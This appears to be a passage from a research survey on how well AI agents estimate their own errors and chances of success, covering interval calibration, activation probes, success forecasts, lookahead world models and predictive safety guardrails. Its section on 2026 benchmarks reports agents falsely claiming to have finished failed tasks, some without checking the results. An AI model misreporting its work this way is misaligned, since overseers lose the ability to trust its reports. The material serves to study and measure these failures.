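A good forecast also doesn't show how far off it might be, because a forecast could be 50% either because the outcome is random or because the forecaster knows little about it. In the example of the old folder, better forecasting would improve the agent's estimate of the chance that somebody needs the files, but not its judgment of how bad losing them would be.

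### Intervals that are too narrow

The most direct test of a model's stated error is whether its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for intervals on 500 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, in this case 10¹³, so an interval might run from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴.

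Across small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 99% confidence intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show. The third column of the table converts each result into an error in s, assuming that the model's errors are normally distributed and centred on zero.

| Confidence requested | Written intervals that contained the answer | Factor by which s is too small | Intervals from token probabilities that contained it |
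|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 2.4 | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 2.8 | 90% |

The factor grows because a 99% interval should be much wider than a 90% one, but the model's intervals contained about the same share of answers at both levels. The s an agent infers from such an interval therefore depends on which confidence level it asked for.

Suppose an agent states errors that are 2.8 times too small for both A and B, whose true errors are 2 and 6. It would assume errors of 0.7 and 2.1, and the adjusted values would be 9.73 for A and 9.64 for B. The agent still chooses A over B, but would switch to B if the factor were above 2.9. Even below that factor, it could choose B if it is more overconfident about unfamiliar actions such as B. It also prefers A to action C, which is a mistake because C is worth exactly 9 and A's correctly adjusted value is only 8.46.

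#### Do models neglect the tails?

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model's information implies a full distribution of plausible answers, but that the model uses only one continuous slice of it on each attempt. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between attempts. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution, so a nominal 99% interval contains the true answer only 0.99 × β of the time.

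With β = 0.65, the hypothesis predicts that 90%, 95% and 99% intervals will contain the answer 58.5%, 62% and 64% of the time. The observed figures were 63%, 59% and 64%, each with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the fit is reasonable. However, the model may write roughly the same interval whatever confidence level the user requests, and this simpler explanation fits about as well.

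If the hypothesis is right, the slice moves between attempts, so a developer could ask for the same interval many times and build a wider one from the more extreme endpoints. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the correct interval for any β with enough attempts. One assumption is that the full distribution is accurate, so this method, like other forms of repetition, misses errors that the attempts share.

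#### Width, age and missing answers

A very wide interval would nearly always contain the answer but be of little use, so Epstein and colleagues used the Winkler score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the answer. The penalty is 20 times the distance between the interval and the answer for a 90% interval, and 200 times for a 99% interval. Lower scores are better. The intervals from token probabilities scored worse than the written ones at 90% (33.3 against 27.9), slightly better at 95% (52.7 against 55.6) and clearly better at 99% (191 against 238).

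These models were small even in 2025, so the 65% is not an estimate for current ones. Forecasting has improved rapidly, so newer models plausibly write better intervals too, but this is only indirect evidence. Researchers with an answer key can also widen the intervals until they contain the answer often enough, but value estimates usually lack one.

### Does a model hold better information than it states?

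The results from GPT-4o-mini suggest that a model's written confidence can leave out information the model has computed. The range of answers implied by its token probabilities was wider than its written range, and was more realistic at the highest level of confidence. Miao and Ungar looked for such information deeper inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

As a network processes text, each of its layers computes several thousand numbers, called activations. Miao and Ungar recorded these at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. They also had the model attempt each question 50 times to measure its success rate, then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict this rate. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's prediction rises as the activations move along it.

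For the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success rate on questions it had not been fitted to. A second probe, fitted to the model's stated confidence, explained up to 85% of the variation in that confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain accurate information about their reliability but do not use it when they state their confidence.

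Adding a multiple of a confidence direction to the activations also changed the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. Using the accuracy probe to decide how far to shift the confidence on each question reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

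This shows that the activations contain useful information about success and that the confidence direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model can assess itself. Miao and Ungar fitted the accuracy probe using an answer key, which the model does not have. The probe may also be picking up properties of the question. If a model usually fails at long geometry problems, activations that represent "long" and "geometry" are enough to predict failure without any self-assessment. Researchers could test this by checking whether another model's activations predict the first model's success equally well.

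Because this probe uses activations from before the answer, it also gives every answer to a question the same rating. Like the estimator in Xia and colleagues' simulation, it can help an agent recognize a hard question but not choose the better of two answers to it.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity below 0.04 means that the accuracy and confidence directions are about as unrelated as chance would make them. But perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings if the activations along them tend to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for accuracy and for confidence, and found them nearly as far apart as random sets.

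The two directions were opposed when Miao and Ungar asked the model for a confidence and a solution together, with similarity as low as −0.63 in one layer. When they asked only for a confidence, the similarity reached +0.26 in another layer. They suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign of competence. But their prompt asked for the confidence first, and the opposition appeared in activations taken before the model wrote anything. The finding also may not extend to larger models, since GPT-5 scored better in ConfidenceBench with standard reasoning effort than with low effort.

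A probe for value judgments would be harder to build, because researchers would first need a large set of actions whose true values they knew.

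## Can an agent predict whether its own attempt will succeed?

Researchers rarely know the true value of an agent's actions, but they can often check whether the agent completed its task. If the task is to fix a program, for example, they can run hidden tests on the fix. They can therefore ask an agent how likely its attempt is to succeed and compare its answers with the results. Such a forecast covers a whole trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions. Many value estimates depend on this forecast, because a plan worth 10 if it works is worth much less if it will probably fail.

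### From single steps to a whole task

Small risks add up over a long task. If each step has a 2% chance of causing a failure that the agent cannot repair, a 50-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so if the agent misreads a file at step 3, any work based on that file can be wrong. Other risks come from outside the model, such as a search tool that returns outdated results or a user who leaves out something important. But the agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it.

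An obvious way to forecast a task is to multiply the agent's confidence in each step, but this can fail even when every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50% for each is calibrated. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If both steps succeed on heads, however, the true chance is 50%. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it is zero. In general, when two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is

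p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In real tasks, success on different steps is often positively correlated, so multiplying the steps' success rates gives too low an estimate. Lin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carry out household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent got all 20 right 62% of the time.

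Overconfidence about single steps has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. If an agent states 90% for each of four independent steps that really succeed 75% of the time, multiplying gives a 66% chance that all four succeed, but the true chance is 32%. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, calibration errors rose from 0.16–0.20 on single questions to 0.36–0.53 on whole chains.

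One could instead count a step as successful only if the agent can still complete the task after it. Lin and colleagues note that the coin example then no longer works. But to judge a step this way, the agent must already be able to forecast the rest of the task.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

The alternative is to ask directly for the chance of overall success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, and it could read the code but not run it. For estimates made before the attempt, it saw only the task and the project. For estimates made afterwards, it also saw the proposed change. In another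 version of the later estimate, its instructions were to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
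| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average is far too high. The Brier scores of these estimates ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by answering 50% every time. The errors were mostly overestimates. On tasks that failed, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher, while on tasks that succeeded, only 11% were below 30%.

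All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before starting the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information. The difference could be due to chance, because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. The 95% interval for Claude's AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. For GPT, it is 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after.

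Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% before the work began, because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing tidy code, but the change failed.

#### Doubt in the middle of a task

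The reviewer also assessed unfinished trajectories at the quarter, half and three-quarter points. Its average estimate of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The drop was mostly uninformative, because estimates fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed. For Claude, they fell slightly more in the successful attempts. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

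GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. GPT's predicted chances of success dropped closer to the low success rate, but they were no better at distinguishing the attempts that would fail from those that would succeed.

#### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. In one case, a one-line change to a library catalogue failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after finding that a later function would still leave out the new field.

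Such an instruction can help by making the reviewer more pessimistic about everything or about faulty work in particular. It did only the first for GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for successful changes and 12 points for failed ones. Someone with a record of outcomes can get the same benefit by rescaling the ordinary estimates. Kaddour and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success rates, and reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01. Platt scaling did better than the instruction because it could lower the estimates by as much as needed to match the outcomes. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so GPT's AUROC would still be about 0.58.

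Looking for bugs may have given the other two models new information. Estimates fell by 16 points on Claude's failed changes and 8 points on its successful ones, and by 18 and 5 points on Gemini's. With so few tasks, these differences could also be due to chance.

Favouritism toward a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own changes and the other's. Both rated GPT's changes higher, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

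### Deciding whether to take a job

An overconfident agent may accept work it should refuse. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at telling them apart, and only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

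They then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. Half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve. Accepting all of them, or none, would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each model saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next.

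The models decided sensibly given their own estimates. They accepted contracts fairly consistently when their stated chance of success was above some threshold, and they were somewhat averse to risk. But a model that estimates a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 40% will accept the contract and lose 20 cents on average.

Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it became more cautious without getting better at recognizing which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning about nothing. After nine contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in both experiments because a model could otherwise solve the task before making its prediction.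 Models that reason before predicting might do better.

### Overconfidence late in long tasks

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it works and learns more about the task. They asked ten models for a new forecast after every action on 499 software tasks. Only four models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed. The models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others.

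This seems to conflict with the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed. The reason might be that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer and told it to consider signs of confusion.

#### Reading calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues propose measuring such changes by asking the agent, after each step, for the probability that the whole task will succeed. An evaluator compares each forecast with the final result and can compute the expected calibration error over all the forecasts together. But a forecast that is too low early on can cancel one that is too high later, so the evaluator should also calculate, for each step, the average forecast minus the success rate of the attempts that reached that step. A positive difference means the agent was overconfident at that step.

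| Model and task | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions needing several searches | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household chores | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household chores | +30 | +83 |

The agents were overconfident late in the task in all four cases, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Qwen2.5-32B's combined calibration error was a moderate 0.125 because two larger errors in opposite directions partly offset each other.

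An agent can become overconfident in this sense without raising its forecast. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts will succeed, and 50 of the successful ones finish by step 20 while all the other attempts are still running. Only 10 of the 50 remaining attempts will succeed. An agent that states 60% throughout is right on average at the start but 40 points too high at step 20. To stay calibrated, it must lower its forecast for attempts that run long. This effect cannot explain Barkan and colleagues' result, because they kept finished attempts in their averages.

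The number of steps taken is therefore a useful predictor by itself. Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a simple formula based only on the step number. On the household chores, the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama, while the agents' stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's 0.29 means it was usually more confident when it was going to fail. On the search questions, where most attempts took about three steps, the step number was a weak predictor. Gemini's confidence ranked attempts better than the formula did, but its probabilities were much less accurate than the formula's. For Qwen2.5-32B, neither method was clearly better.

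The agents' confidence in single steps did not reveal the problem. It was too low on average throughout the household chores, even as their forecasts for the whole task became far too high. When an agent made its first mistake, typically in the first third of the attempt, it was about 85% confident in that action. In about 60% of these attempts, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than 10% ended in success. Lin and colleagues blame the failures on the steps used to undo the damage, since each attempt was limited to 50 steps.

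#### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A forecast of success can have a good AUROC but be no help in choosing between plans, as with the estimator that Xia and colleagues simulated. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that confidence can be higher in successful attempts because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. To isolate the effect of how well the attempt is going, an evaluator has to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

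In Hathidara's tests, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model predicted whether its own attempts would succeed with AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.58. A formula based on the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.80 to 0.86 in two environments and 0.79 in the third. Training the model on the outcomes of its attempts mainly taught it which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

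#### When the last forecast is a good one

Final forecasts are much better in some kinds of work. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models, with up to a trillion parameters, as they answered difficult questions, many of which required long web searches. The models' confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through.

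Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of approach. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for ambassadors, with 70% confidence, then changed its approach twice before it found the right person, so its early confidence was about searches it soon abandoned. On the hardest set of web questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of approach, and confidence predicted success much better after the last change.

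These results probably differ from the software results because the finished work is easier to check. An agent that has found a candidate can compare that person with each clue in the question. A reviewer of a code change cannot see the hidden tests and, in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, could not run the program either.

### Adapting other measures to whole tasks

Instead of asking for a forecast, a developer can apply the methods developed for single answers to a whole trajectory. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three approaches on five models, using tool-based tasks that included customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company:

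- They combined the probabilities that the model gave to the words of each action.
- They ran the task three more times and compared the attempts.
- They showed the model the record of its attempt and asked whether it had succeeded.

| Method | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing final messages | Three more attempts | 0.603 |
| Token probabilities of actions | None | 0.628 |
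| Asking another model whether attempts had the same outcome | Three more attempts and three judgments | 0.686 |
| Self-assessment | One more model call | 0.691 |
| Comparing the actions taken | Three more attempts | 0.705 |

These averages use the best-scoring version of each method for every model and type of task, so they are too high for methods with several versions, for the same reason that an agent overrates its favourite option. Token probabilities had the most versions and still did poorly. A developer without a record of outcomes would not know which version to choose, and the difference can be large. For one model on the phone company's tasks, averaging a probability score over all actions gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first action gave 0.23.

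Self-assessment was more reliable, but its performance also varied. One version's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on a general set of tool-use tasks, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on airline tasks. Li and colleagues also found that the final stated confidence usually beat comparisons of eight complete attempts, with a fraction of the computation.

Comparing attempts is also unreliable when they all fail in the same way. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the phone company's tasks, and judging whether its attempts had the same outcome predicted success worse than chance there, with an AUROC of 0.34. Bouchard and Chauhan add that another language model played the customer, which may have caused some of the failures. Differences between attempts therefore reflect the customer's behaviour as well as the agent's. Outside a simulation, an agent may be unable to repeat a task, such as deleting a folder,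 to compare the results.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Recent tests mostly record whether an agent claims to have finished, not how likely it thinks it is to have succeeded. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine leading models 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 stages that built on the agent's own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every stage in only 18.5% of its attempts. An agent with an 81% chance of success at each of eight independent stages would complete all eight about as often. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

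Passing its own tests is limited evidence that an agent's attempt succeeded. In *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark in which agents extend their own code, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's test passing also passed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%. The agents rarely noticed these earlier failures. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its actions testing whether the previous stage had failed.

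Results from robot control vary widely. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let language models act as agents, claimed to have finished in 82% and 71% of their failed attempts. They made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. The agents often already had evidence that they had failed, since a fresh model that saw only the last images they had received recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

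In *CodeActionBench* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in only 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34% or 27% of its failures, depending on the program that ran it. Between 12 and 21 of Opus's 75 attempts ended without a report, so it might have made more false claims if it had always finished.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to read a description of a command-line task and estimate their probability of completing it. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2's 13-point overestimate is much smaller than the 34 to 77 points in Kaddour and colleagues' standard estimates, but the tasks differ, so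 this does not prove that newer models forecast better.

### What a success forecast leaves out

All these forecasts concern one goal with a yes-or-no result. An agent that deletes a folder to free disk space passes a test that checks only the free space, even if somebody needed the files. It could therefore be perfectly calibrated about success and still do a lot of harm. Kaddour and colleagues note that even the goal can be hard to score outside programming, for example when the task is to write or design something.

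A forecast also treats all failures alike. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which is not.

An error in the forecast also matters more when failure would be worse. It changes the value estimate by the error in the probability times the difference in value between success and failure. Suppose success is worth 10 in both cases, but failure is worth −5 for the file and −300 for the email. If the forecast has a standard error of 10 percentage points, it adds an error of 1.5 to the estimated value of opening the file and 31 to that of sending the email. The agent's error s could therefore be about twenty times larger for the email, even though the agent forecasts both actions equally well and knows exactly how bad each failure would be.

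## Can an agent tell when it has misjudged what an action will do?

A forecast of success covers a whole task, but an agent usually chooses one action at a time. To rate an action, it has to predict what the action will lead to and judge how good that result would be. Many agents make the prediction explicit through a method called lookahead:

1. A language model proposes several actions.
2. For each action, it describes what it expects to happen next.
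3. It rates each action in the light of that description.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest rating.

A world model is a model that predicts what an action will do. An agent can use these predictions to compare actions before choosing one, which is called lookahead. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier system, WebDreamer, that used lookahead to raise a web-browsing agent's success rate from 26% to 37%. But lookahead also exposes the agent to the optimizer's curse, because the agent is more likely to choose an action when it overestimates how well that action will turn out. To correct for this, the agent would need to know which of its predictions are unreliable.

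### More options without better results

Ni and colleagues observed the curse directly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. In each round, the players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together, so an agent has to predict the result of its own orders without knowing what the other six will do.

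The game suits this test because a rules program can compute the next board from any set of orders. Ni and colleagues checked the program by replaying 33,279 recorded games and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced exactly. They could then compute what would have happened if a player had given different orders, which a record of past decisions cannot show.

In the test of the curse, the agent considered up to 32 sets of orders per move, all from a program trained on human games. The world model, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 320,000 recorded changes from one board to the next. It predicted the board after each set of orders. The agent scored each predicted board by its supply centres, plus a small bonus for surviving units, and chose the orders with the highest score. As the number of options grew, the predicted gain from the chosen orders grew too, but the actual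 gain did not.

The overestimate grows with the number of options because the model's errors differ between options. If the model overrated every option by the same amount, the overestimate would be equally large with one option or 32. Since the actual gain stayed flat, the predictions must have contained little information about which orders were better. The weight w in the shrinkage formula was therefore close to zero, so an agent that knew how large its errors typically were would have almost ignored the differences between its predictions.

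The same world model was much more useful when Ni and colleagues also gave it the other players' orders. More options then led to larger actual gains, and with ten options the agent did nearly as well as it would have with the rules program. The share of boards that each model predicted exactly shows how much depended on those orders:

| World model | All orders given | Only the agent's orders given | Movement rounds, all orders given | Movement rounds, only the agent's orders given |
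|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 20,000 training examples | 59.7% | 20.1% | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, 320,000 training examples | 88.4% | 25.4% | 77.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol, no fine-tuning | 40.5% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% |

An exact match is a demanding standard because one misplaced unit makes the whole board wrong. Even so, sixteen times as much training data hardly helped in movement rounds when the other players' orders were unknown. Applying the agent's own orders and leaving everyone else's units in place was right just as often (1.9%). GPT-6-Sol ran at low reasoning effort, so it might do better with more reasoning.

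#### Errors in comparing two actions

To choose well between two actions, an agent needs to predict how their results will differ. Ni and colleagues tested this by replacing a player's actual orders with alternatives while keeping the other players' orders the same. Sometimes the new orders did not change the next board. Given only the agent's orders, GPT-6-Sol still predicted a difference in 40% of these cases, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did so in 60%.

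One reason is that the model has to imagine the other players' moves separately for each option. Suppose two sets of orders are equally good and both fail if a neighbour attacks. If the model imagines an attack for the first but not the second, it rates the second higher. If it assumed the same attack for both, the error would lower both ratings and cancel in the comparison. When Ni and colleagues supplied the other players' orders, the Qwen model's false differences fell to 29%.

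GPT-6-Sol's rose to 83%, however, so unknown opponents cannot be the only cause. Random variation may be part of the explanation. The researchers sent 17 groups of repeated prompts to each model at a temperature of zero, which should remove most randomness. GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time in only three groups, while the fine-tuned models did so in all 17. Repeating a prediction would reveal this variation, but it would not reveal a wrong assumption about the opponents that recurs each time.

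#### Plans that work only in imagination

The models also overestimated how often whole plans would succeed, even when the agent was not choosing among several options. Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten rounds inside each world model, then replayed its orders in the real game. A plan succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. When the model was given only the agent's orders, 83.6% of plans succeeded in GPT-6-Sol's simulation, but only 39.8% in the real game. For the small Qwen model, the figures were 82.8% and 41.2%.

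A fixed plan is at a disadvantage in the real game because it can't respond to opponents. But even when the same agent could choose its orders as the game went on, it succeeded 65% of the time, well below the imagined success rates. The world model could cause this gap by predicting opponents who are too passive.

This error differs from the one that grew with the number of options. If an agent overestimates every plan's success by about 40 points, it can use a record of outcomes to correct its forecasts, but not its ranking of the plans.

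Small errors also add up when a model predicts from its own predictions. With only the agent's orders, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86.5 out of 100 for individual units when it received the true board before each round. After five rounds of working from its own predicted boards, it scored 55.4.

#### Did the models know they were guessing?

The Diplomacy experiments do not show whether an agent can tell when it has misjudged an action, because the models predicted a single board without stating their confidence. Ni and colleagues collected probabilities in a second test, using records from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models predicted how a price would change over the next hour, gave a range for the change, and stated the probability that the price would stay the same.

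The models without fine-tuning, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the chance of no change, especially over longer periods. Ni and colleagues also scored the whole predicted distribution with a measure that penalizes inaccurate forecasts and ranges that are too wide or too narrow, so lower scores are better. Given only the agent's own trades, GPT-6-Sol scored 0.47 cents, while a simple forecast of no change scored 0.37. The fine-tuned Qwen models scored 0.31 to 0.32, and the smaller one also gave accurate probabilities of no change at five minutes, one hour and 24 hours. A model can therefore learn roughly how uncertain a situation is from records of real outcomes, at least where outcomes are plentiful and easy to measure.

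### When a model's predictions repeat its own beliefs

Lookahead can also fail for reasons other than people's choices. Chen and Chen studied household tasks in ALFWorld, where only the agent acts. They took 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each, one of which was always impossible at that moment. A planning program, given the location of every object, calculated the fewest steps needed to finish the task after each action, which gave an exact value for every choice.

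Three open models rated the actions from 1 to 9. Chen and Chen changed only the note that the model read alongside each action, and counted how often it gave the highest rating to a best action:

| Note beside each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The same predictions, attached to the wrong actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
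| What would really happen | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True outcomes raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by −1.2 to +0.1 points. The models were clearly using the predictions, because mismatched ones made their choices worse. But the predictions added almost no information beyond what the ratings already reflected.

In one case, Llama had to examine a CD under a lamp and was standing at a bin that contained the CD. Without a note, it correctly rated taking the CD (7.34) above going to the bin (6.82). It then predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD. This raised the rating of that move to 7.47, so Llama chose it. The move would actually have done nothing, because the agent was already at the bin. When Llama was given the true result, its rating of the move fell to 5.04.

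Mistakes like this were typical of the smallest model, Llama, which described 86% of impossible actions as having worked, including 95% of its attempts to move an object it wasn't holding. Without notes, its ratings separated possible from impossible actions no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and its predictions did only slightly better (0.57).

Qwen and Gemma described only 25% and 27% of impossible actions as having worked, but this did not improve their choices. They correctly predicted the failure 84% and 80% of the time when they had already rated the impossible action lowest, compared with 62% in other decisions.

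A model's prediction and its rating therefore share many errors, as two answers from the same model do. For all three models, ratings with and without the predictions correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 within each decision. An agent that treated agreement between its prediction and its rating as a sign of reliability would gain confidence from repeating its own belief.

Chen and Chen told the models to check whether an action was possible before predicting its result, but this did little to help. Llama then described only 32% of impossible actions as having worked, but it also wrongly predicted that a quarter of the possible ones would fail, and its choices did not improve. Reading predictions from Qwen, the better model, raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, while reading Llama's predictions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points.

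#### Why lookahead still helped over whole tasks

In complete tasks, Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3% over 134 games. Using true outcomes instead gave 88.8%, or two fewer games won. This is surprising because most of Qwen's predictions were wrong. When it predicted that an unvisited place held the object it needed and then went there, the object was there only 32% of the time.

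That is still about twice the 16% success rate of first visits without lookahead, so the predictions reflected sensible guesses about where people keep things. They also helped the agent remember what it had already seen. In a search for a watch, Qwen without lookahead visited the same twelve shelves twice and never finished. With lookahead, it tried other furniture and found the watch in a drawer after wrongly predicting that it would be in several other places. Across all games, the share of moves that returned to a place already visited fell from 39% without lookahead to 32% with it.

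Chen and Chen tested whether lookahead helps by reminding the agent of what it has already seen. They gave the agent a note that only repeated what it had last seen at each destination. The note raised success to 87.3%, producing two-thirds of the improvement seen with lookahead. A higher success rate after adding lookahead is therefore poor evidence that a model predicts well.

Choosing the highest-rated option can make an agent perform worse. Gemma completed 77.6% of the games when it took its first choice, but only 70.9% when it rated several options without lookahead and took the best. Using its own predictions to look ahead raised this to 76.9%.

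Chen and Chen measured the accuracy of the choices and predictions, but did not ask how confident the models were in any prediction. They calculated each rating as the average of the nine scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. The spread of those probabilities might have been larger for less accurate ratings, but they used only the average, so we don't know whether the spread could have served as an error estimate. All three models were fairly small, and Qwen ran without extended reasoning.

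### Warnings that do not prevent harm

Developers also use world models as guardrails, which predict whether an action would break a safety rule before the agent carries it out. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents without these predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents whose actions a guardrail could block. The agents did office work on a computer and simulated household chores.

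Optional predictions made two of the four agents slightly less safe in the computer tasks. Blocking made all four safer there, but its effects on the household chores were mixed, and some agents completed fewer tasks. Blocking also used about six times as much text per computer task, because the agent had to revise and recheck blocked actions.

The predictions were often unreliable. A model could have high overall accuracy while missing many dangerous actions, because most actions were harmless and it classified those correctly. An agent that relied only on overall accuracy would therefore underestimate its error on dangerous actions, where errors matter most. Several models were also much worse at recognizing risks that would arise a few steps later.

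Better predictions did not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model's predictions for one agent with the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. The agent scored 84.7 out of 100 for safety, compared with 85.1 when it used the world model's predictions. Each check covered only one action, so the agent could still break a rule later. In another example, an agent relied on a prediction of zero risk and went ahead without checking anything else.

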